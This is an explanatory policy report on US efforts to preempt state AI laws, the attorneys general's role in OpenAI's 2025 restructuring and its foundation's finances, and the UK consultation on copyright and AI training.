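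Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She publicly cited the text itself and the lack of any federal law to protect children. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said Congress could not stop states from "standing in the gap" until it passed such laws. These reasons were close to the advocates' arguments and to what she had said before the compromise.

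The timing suggests that Monday's calls were not the main reason she changed position. Lobbyists were already hearing about her amendment by 2 p.m., a few hours after Davis went on air. Callers had more time to influence the senators who changed position that night, but by then the amendment was gaining supporters for other reasons. Some opposition also predated the calls. Hawley had promised on Bannon's podcast the previous Tuesday to get the moratorium out of the bill, according to the Texas Tribune (2025).

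Davis also texted Trump directly, which his listeners could not do, and urged him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). If Trump had endorsed the compromise at 1 a.m., some Republicans might have held firm.

The calls probably helped. Most voters had never heard of the provision, and Republicans had not settled on a party position. In experiments on state legislators, contact worked under these conditions. The callers were also loyal Republican voters, whom senators fear in primaries. But no one has published how many calls each office received, and there was no group of senators who received none for comparison. The evidence that the whole coalition defeated the moratorium is much stronger than the evidence that any one part of it did.

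### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state lines and that companies cannot reasonably build a different version for each state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said a patchwork of state laws was impossible for startups, which cannot afford large legal departments. Others worry about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the moratorium would let companies build technology for the military and important industries without interference from state politicians.

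Preemption can also be defended on democratic grounds. A developer that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so California's legislature can end up regulating products for people in Texas, who have no vote in California. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, made a more partisan argument, writing that the moratorium stops "blue states like California and New York" from handing the country's future to China.

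Opponents, including the Minnesota legislator Eric Lucero, replied that many industries already cope with different state rules. The argument about startups is also weaker against laws like SB 53, which puts its main duties on very large developers, than against broad laws on hiring or lending software that small firms sell.

Many opponents of the moratorium accepted that federal rules would be better than 50 separate sets of state rules. They objected most to the lack of any replacement for the state laws. Congress would have blocked the states for up to a decade and promised to write federal rules later, after it had failed for years to pass a national privacy law.

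### The return in late 2025

Republicans tried again within five months. On November 17, 2025, news outlets reported that House leaders were considering putting preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump had been silent in July, but this time he campaigned for preemption, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged Democrats to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained the moratorium.

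Congress left preemption out. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the industry had used up political capital and made Trump look weak, and that preemption with no federal substitute was now "dead in the water". The sponsors of the 2026 bills all offered new federal rules in exchange for preemption, which fits that prediction.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for the part of federal broadband funding not meant for building networks. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

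A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law only through the Constitution, statutes, treaties, and regulations that Congress has authorized. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order. The order could still make passing a law riskier and more expensive for a state. It also moved the fight from Congress, where opponents of preemption had won twice, to agencies run by unelected officials.

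Federal pressure worked best on bills that had not yet passed, especially in Republican-run states. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on advanced models after the White House intervened. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill pointed to $900 million in federal broadband funds the state might lose. Safety duties for developers met the most resistance. The White House was more tolerant of state rules on companion chatbots and children, and protections for children, which have the most sympathetic advocates, usually went ahead.

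### The state laws that went ahead

The threat didn't stop states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with industry members, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, three weeks after the order.

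Illinois went further than either with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, so most Republican legislators voted for it despite Trump's warning. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of the threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill was on the governor's desk in mid-June, and by late July a summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office listed it among existing state statutes.

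Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, the broadest state law on AI discrimination, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because businesses had been attacking the law long before the executive order.

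On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes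 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft would have affected more than safety. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Authors and artists can use these summaries to find out whether a company may have copied their work, so overriding the law would have weakened their position in any argument about payment.

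The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a real compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and recommended narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Public First network, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Carson's group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and 203 state legislators announced their opposition that month.

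The sponsors narrowed the plan in July, when they introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. After the election Trahan proposed narrowing it again.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions, in states that wanted the federal money | 5 years | None |
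| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the official summary | The same subjects, plus emergency power to suspend a dangerous model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Not stated | Similar to the FRONTIER Act |

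The FRONTIER Act explicitly preserves general consumer law, rules for businesses that use AI, and state laws that protect minors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the act's preemption clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause does not appear to cover California's training-data law. States would lose the power to write stricter duties in the preempted areas, but their attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules.

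Trahan published the latest revision on November 19, 16 days after Democrats won the House. The ads, the state legislators' letter and the election all added pressure for the changes, and Trahan had invited criticism of the June draft. There is no direct evidence of which mattered most. The election is the most likely reason for the latest revision, because Democrats no longer needed to offer as much to get a bill through the House.

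Under Trahan's "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. If it gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand. This would preserve the strong laws citizens had won in their own states and cover people in states with none. But companies wanted preemption mainly to get a single national rule, which this approach would deny them, so Obernolte and Trump may have little reason to accept it.

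The comparison gets harder when laws differ in kind. A state might require faster reports while the federal law requires stricter audits, and developers would dispute which law is more protective. Unless Congress says who decides, that question would go to the courts. Any bill that has not passed by January will lapse when the current Congress ends, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The state laws will remain in force in the meantime.

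## Who owns the gains: the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

State AI laws mostly regulate how companies build and sell AI, and rarely address who owns the profits. Older state laws on charities do affect the profits of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because it began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the charity's control. Within five months, it dropped that part of the plan under pressure from two attorneys general, while dozens of organizations campaigned against it. OpenAI still removed the limit on its investors' profits.

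### The limit on investors' profits

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. Its mission today is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money but remained under its control. Each investor and employee would negotiate a maximum return, and any profit above that limit would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

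Removing the limits on investors' and employees' returns transfers money from the nonprofit to shareholders, but only if the company is extremely successful. Suppose the company eventually pays out a total of V and the limits add up to K. Under the old structure, the nonprofit received V − K once V passed K, and very little before that. Since October 2025 it has owned ordinary shares, initially 26% of the company, which are worth 0.26 × V. The nonprofit therefore receives less under the new structure only if V is more than about 1.35 times K.

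OpenAI has never published K. The table uses an assumed value of $1 trillion and leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier stake (about 2%) and a right it received in 2025 to extra shares.

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part with profit limits | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
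| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The 26% stake is better for the nonprofit than the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but worse if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history. The public would also have the most reason to want a share in that second case.

The limits on investors' profits may already have been weakening. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years, and the nonprofit's claim would shrink even without a restructuring.

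OpenAI (2024) argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares. If that was true, keeping the limits might have left the nonprofit with a claim on a much smaller company.

### Why attorneys general had a say

US law commits a charity's assets to its purpose, but the people it is meant to benefit usually cannot sue if the directors misuse those assets. A state attorney general sues on their behalf. Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI. Delaware's had it because OpenAI is incorporated there, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's had it because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

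Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys general, so they could in principle vote out one who handled the case badly, but they could not vote on the restructuring itself. People elsewhere, who make up nearly all of the humanity OpenAI promised to benefit, could only write letters.

California had used this power on a large scale before. When nonprofit health care providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, attorneys general made sure some of their wealth went to new foundations. The California Wellness Foundation, which received the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet, later signed the petition about OpenAI.

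### From the December plan to the October settlement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. California's deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI on December 6 to ask how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to Johnson's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To A For-Profit Company*.

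OpenAI published its plan on December 27. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That corporation would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

In April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 California foundations, unions and civic groups, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt the conversion. Its members included the San Francisco Foundation, the California Teamsters and LatinoProsperity. The coalition wanted Bonta to calculate the market value of the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable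 assets*.

The coalition valued the assets at up to $300 billion, about what the whole company was worth at the time. The nonprofit's share was probably worth much less, because investors and employees already had a claim to profits up to their limits.

About two weeks later, a group that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter. The signatories thought no price would be enough for the nonprofit to give up control over how AGI is developed, because that control was essential to its purpose. Fortune contrasted their position with the coalition's focus on getting a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up.

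On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). In the same announcement its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ordinary stock would replace the profit limits. He argued that the limits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

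EyesOnOpenAI met Bonta that month, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, and followed up with another letter. The two offices spent the summer negotiating, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion. The warrant gives back some of the extreme gains the nonprofit lost, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers.

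Neither attorney general approved the deal as such. Each promised not to object as long as OpenAI accepted conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, and it can remove them.
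- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. California can hire experts to review such a change and bill the Foundation.
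- Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

California's conditions do not require the Foundation to keep a minimum share of the company or spend a minimum amount. They also let the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N stock.

### What the campaigners asked for and what they got

Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

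| Demand | Mainly from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the conversion until Bonta has valued the assets | EyesOnOpenAI | Refused. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, while California relied on OpenAI's representations |
| Transfer the assets to independent charities | EyesOnOpenAI | Refused. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Not For Private Gain | Partly met. It chooses directors and has a veto on safety, but no longer manages the business |
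| Put the mission ahead of profit | Not For Private Gain | Met for safety and security decisions only |
| Keep profits above the limits for the nonprofit | Not For Private Gain | Refused. The Foundation got shares and the warrant instead |
| Let the nonprofit govern AGI | Not For Private Gain | Refused, apart from the safety veto |
| Keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Not For Private Gain | Met in the company's published principles, but not in its certificate of incorporation |

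The campaigners did better on control than on money, but the Foundation's stake also grew. Press reports in January 2025 had put the planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. The Foundation therefore received perhaps $35 billion to $85 billion more than it would have under the reported terms. The baseline is uncertain because OpenAI never published an offer.

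The nonprofit's control may also be weaker than it looks. Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The new safety veto answers part of that criticism if the committee is willing to use it. But most directors owe duties to both the Foundation and the company, so using the veto would mean overruling their own decisions.

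### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI had published its original position, so there is no doubt that it moved. The harder question is who moved it.

The evidence that the attorneys general influenced the restructuring is unusually good. They could have gone to court to block the conversion, and OpenAI and Jennings both credited them with the change. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company made several changes because of its discussions with them. OpenAI had reason to flatter officials who would continue to supervise it, but the signed conditions match what the two offices said they were seeking.

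The petitioners' role is less clear. EyesOnOpenAI calls itself "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Its April petition can't have started that investigation, because Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI in December. In October 2025 Bonta said the work had taken a year and a half, which would put its start in the spring of 2024 (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Other letters may have reached the office earlier.

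The April campaigns may still have made the officials' demands tougher. OpenAI reversed course within a month of them, and "civic leaders" could refer to the petitioners, or to the advisers OpenAI had recruited for its own nonprofit commission. Detailed letters from lawyers and former employees gave the two offices arguments they could use, which signatures alone would not have done. No official has said which conditions came from the letters.

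Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing it at the same time for abandoning its mission. The lawsuit made a full separation riskier, because OpenAI might later have had to undo it. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and the board refused. After that, $30 billion would have looked very low, so Musk may have done more than the petitioners to increase the Foundation's stake. But he did not get the for-profit company dismantled, as he wanted, and his suit does not explain conditions such as quarterly meetings with Bonta's office.

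Investors wanted the nonprofit to have less control and the limits on their profits removed. According to TechBriefly (2025), OpenAI had two years to complete its conversion or the money it had raised could turn into debt. This probably strengthened the attorneys general's position, since a long court case could have made OpenAI miss the deadline. The result looks like a compromise in which the officials kept the nonprofit in charge and the investors got ordinary shares without profit limits.

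### The Foundation in 2026

On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims (DW). Musk had asked that OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion (Michigan Public, 2026), more than the Foundation's whole stake was worth when the restructuring closed. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal (Daily Journal).

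In May the coalition cited evidence from the trial in a letter asking Bonta to reopen the settlement and order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked him to investigate an OpenAI contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares (Russell). OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

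Two of the coalition's leaders, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US stock offerings, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of having a charity in control. They pointed out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. By early December Bonta had not publicly reopened the settlement.

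In September the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, giving it two directors who do not also sit on the company's board. Delaware had required it to have two within a year. The Foundation's other nine directors serve on both boards, according to the coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

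The Foundation is now the largest US charity by assets. Its first tax filing since the restructuring valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The filing also shows that it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That was about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

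The Foundation has since increased its spending. In March it announced plans to spend $1 billion in 2026, mainly on the life sciences and protecting society from AI risks (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026)). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

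Even $1 billion in spending would be only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. It has a reasonable excuse for a slow start, since nearly all its wealth is in shares that do not yet trade on a stock exchange, and it had only about $14 million at the beginning of 2025. A listing would weaken that excuse. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI risks, without a deadline.

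Community groups have received much less. The fund for them awarded $40.5 million in December 2025 and $9.5 million in June 2026, and it planned to award another $50 million later in the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). OpenAI's advisory commission, which included the labor leader Dolores Huerta, had recommended consulting communities extensively about how AI affects them (WTOP). The directors still decide who gets the money, and the public has no vote.

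### Laws that would give the public a share

A legislature could give the public a share of AI wealth without relying on a company's charitable origins. It could create a public wealth fund that owns stock, pay citizens a regular dividend, tax AI companies and spend the revenue, or combine these approaches. Alaska has combined a fund with a dividend since 1982, investing part of the state's oil income and paying residents every year.

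The most ambitious federal proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill, which would move half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a government-owned fund. Altman had suggested a milder plan in a 2021 essay, in which large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment. Taxing shares has an advantage over taxing profits, because a company that spends all its income on data centers may report no profit while its stock rises.

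The payments would be small at today's valuations. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, which Aguilar and Bracy give as the upper end of estimates for its listing, a half stake would be worth $500 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would give about 340 million Americans $59 each. The payments would matter to a household budget only if AI companies became many times more valuable or the fund owned a large part of the whole industry.

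Investors would object that losing half their shares makes it harder to raise money, the same argument OpenAI used against the profit limits. They would probably also challenge the tax in court. Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would profit when the company released models quickly and also be responsible for deciding whether they were safe. Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint about the Foundation's warrant, which rewards fast growth.

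By early December 2026 Congress had not passed Sanders's bill or any other law creating a fund or dividend for Americans or a special tax on AI companies. Public pressure does not seem to have brought such a law closer. The poll that found majority support for Sanders's idea came out after the bill, so it can't be why he wrote it. The Republican majorities in Congress did not take up the bill.

Democrats could pass a law when they take control in January, but their campaigning on AI was mostly about data centers, and President Trump could veto a bill. The petitioners in the OpenAI case did not need a new law, because Bonta and Jennings already had the legal power to act.

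## The United Kingdom's consultation on copyright and AI training

On December 17, 2024, the British government asked the public how copyright law should treat companies that train AI models on other people's books, songs and pictures. It set out four options, and only 3% of respondents chose the one it preferred. Ministers abandoned that option in March 2026. Most respondents wanted developers to buy licenses and disclose what they copied, but Parliament has passed no new law on either.

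### The four options

Copyright lets authors decide who may copy their work. Training involves copying, because a developer has to download text or images before a program can learn from them. The legal term for copying works for computer analysis is text and data mining. British law allows it without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected work generally needs a license. But British copyright law applies only to copying done in Britain, and developers train most of the largest models elsewhere, often in the United States or China.

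The table draws on the analysis in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | What a developer in Britain could copy | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Works it has licensed, plus a few narrow exceptions | Copyright owners big enough to negotiate; developers that train abroad |
| Licensing in all cases | Works it has licensed, with stronger enforcement | Copyright owners, especially if the rule also covered models trained abroad |
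| Broad exception for data mining | Anything it can lawfully access, including free web pages | AI developers, particularly small ones that can't easily train abroad |
| The same exception with an opt-out | Anything it can lawfully access, unless the owner has refused in a form that computers can read | Depends on how many owners opt out |

The consultation's options to leave the law unchanged and to require licensing in all cases are more similar than they sound, because UK law already requires a license for most commercial copying. Supporters of the licensing option mainly wanted help enforcing that law. Authors can't bill or sue a company without knowing that it copied their work, and developers rarely publish a list of the works they copied.

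Licensing income would also be uneven. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual writers, illustrators and photographers, said that few deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small.

The government presented the opt-out as a compromise, but its effect would have depended on how hard it was to use. If opting out took one click, most copyright owners would probably do it, and developers would have to negotiate licenses much as they do now. If it was difficult, most works would stay available by default, and the proposal would work like the broad exception. The loss would then fall mostly on copyright owners without a legal department.

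It is difficult to give copyright holders an easy way to opt out of AI training. Oliver Ilott, a senior official working on AI, gave a House of Lords committee the example of a blogger who reviews a novel and quotes a paragraph from it. Nothing in the blog's code marks that paragraph as the novelist's, so a program collecting the page can't tell that the novelist has opted out (Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026)).

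### What AI developers wanted

Several of the largest developers and many British startups preferred the broad exception. They argued that copyright protects an author's expression and has never covered the facts or ideas in a work. On this view, a developer that trains a model to learn patterns from a million articles uses only what any reader may use. The BioIndustry Association, whose members use AI to develop medicines, said the law should treat a computer analyzing a lawfully obtained text like a person reading it.

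AI companies also argued that copyright law affects where they invest. OpenAI said it could invest in the United States because American law includes fair use, a defense that permits some copying without permission, and that companies need similar certainty before spending billions of pounds in Britain. Anthropic said a broad copyright exception would also help make models safer and less biased. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said developers would train on British work regardless of British law, and "the only difference will be the UK will not see the economic upside".

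Many developers disliked the opt-out too. OpenAI feared that every new training run would need a legal review to find out who had opted out since the last one. But Google supported a modified version, pointing to existing tools that let websites block the programs that collect their pages.

The claim about facts and ideas is strongest for software that analyzes research papers or screens for disease. It is weaker for a model that writes songs, because the model's output can compete with the songs it was trained on. Record companies and publishers said a broad exception would leave them trying to sell something developers could take for free.

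The government found the investment argument hard to assess. A developer choosing where to train also considers electricity prices and the supply of chips, and a large company can already train in whichever country's law suits it best. The British firms that benefit most might therefore be small ones that adapt existing models for particular jobs, since they often do that work in Britain.

### What 11,520 responses can and can't measure

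The consultation closed on February 25, 2025, after receiving 11,520 responses, about 10,100 through an online form and 1,410 by email. The figures the government published in December 2025, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cover only the online form. The figures it published in March 2026 also count preferences that people expressed by email.

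| Option | Online form only | Including emails |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest of the four; no figure given |

The options that would keep copyright law's basic requirement for permission got 95% of the online responses and 91% of all responses. American creators made similar complaints in early 2025 in comments on the US government's AI Action Plan.

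These percentages describe the people who chose to respond, and this self-selection favors whichever group has the most at stake. An illustrator who fears losing commissions has a good reason to fill out a long government form, while someone who might get a slightly better or cheaper AI tool from a broad copyright exception has almost no reason to, and may never hear about the consultation.

The consultation's results could differ greatly from public opinion. Among online respondents, 95% opposed a new exception and 3.5% supported one, a ratio of about 27 to 1. An evenly divided British public would have produced the same result if opponents were about 27 times as likely to respond. That is quite possible when there is only one response for every 6,000 people in the country. The creative industries employ 2.4 million people, according to the Open Data Institute's *Parliamentary ping pong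 gets serious*, so about one in 200 of their workers could have supplied every response.

The consultation can't establish whether the public agreed with the respondents. Most people may well think that companies should pay for what they use, but a survey of a random sample would be a much better way to find out.

The government said the distribution of preferences "partly reflects the large response" from individual creators and the creative industries. Most technology companies that replied favored one of the two exceptions. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that organizations had written and distributed, and officials counted each as a separate response. In March the government added that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors that use the technology.

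A team of about 80 still read every response, including the templates, without using AI, and the March report quotes a template's argument that the opt-out would hurt small creators most. Self-selection matters much less when a government is looking for flaws in its plan, because a single respondent who explains why an opt-out will fail is useful even if nobody else mentions it.

### The fight in the House of Lords

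Opponents also campaigned in public. On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and national newspapers ran matching front pages under the slogan "Make It Fair". Elton John and Paul McCartney were the best-known critics. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture, named both in *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with the ALCS, a society that collects royalties for writers. She said many less famous creators had raised the same concerns.

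The campaign found an opportunity in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about data sharing and digital identity. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party, argued that "what you cannot see, you cannot enforce" and proposed an amendment that would make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

The unelected House of Lords can amend most bills and send them back to the elected House of Commons, but it nearly always gives way. This time it held out for weeks. According to the PPA (2025), a trade body for publishers, the Commons first rejected the amendment because it might cost public money to enforce. Kidron then removed the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may". The Lords passed the new version on May 19, 2025, and the Commons rejected it three days later, again because of the cost.

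PYMNTS's *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament* (2025) reported that the Lords voted against the government again on June 2, by 242 votes to 116. They did so in a further round by 221 to 116. Some members suspected that the government was resisting under American pressure. One quoted a warning from Vice President JD Vance against foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. The minister denied any side deal.

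The two houses agreed on the bill on June 11 without a disclosure duty. Lord Berkeley of Knighton had proposed a final version of the duty, which would have covered anyone who trained a model for a service with links to the United Kingdom (Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025)). The Lords did get a nine-month deadline for the government to publish an economic impact assessment of all four options and a report with proposals, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025). Ministers had first offered 12 months. They also agreed that the report would cover enforcement and models trained overseas.

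### How ministers changed their position

The government first retreated during its dispute with the Lords. On May 22, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Commons that he had thought the opt-out was a workable compromise. "I now accept that that is not the case," he said, as quoted by an MP in a later debate (Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025)).

Officials had not finished analyzing the consultation at that point. In early June a minister told the Lords that the government should not prejudge the 11,500 responses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025), and the government published the first figures six months later. Kyle may have seen early results, but the timing suggests that something other than the final count changed his mind.

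Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, went further when they appeared before the Lords committee on January 13, 2026. Nandy said it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model", and Kendall described the government's new approach as a "reset". When asked to rule out a broad exception, as Australia had done, they declined.

On March 18, 2026, the last day the Act allowed, the government published its report. In it, the government said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but did not name a replacement. It also shelved the broad exception "at this time" and promised to gather more evidence, including on a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research. This narrower exception was the most popular alternative respondents had suggested.

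### Who deserves the credit

What changed is easier to see in this case than in most, because the government published its preference before anyone responded. When it dropped that preference, it cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the AI industry and in other countries' laws.

A single response made no detectable difference to that decision. Removing it would not have changed any published percentage, and a template response repeated an argument that officials had already read thousands of times. Together, the responses made it impossible for ministers to say that creators could accept the opt-out, and the government cited them in its official explanation.

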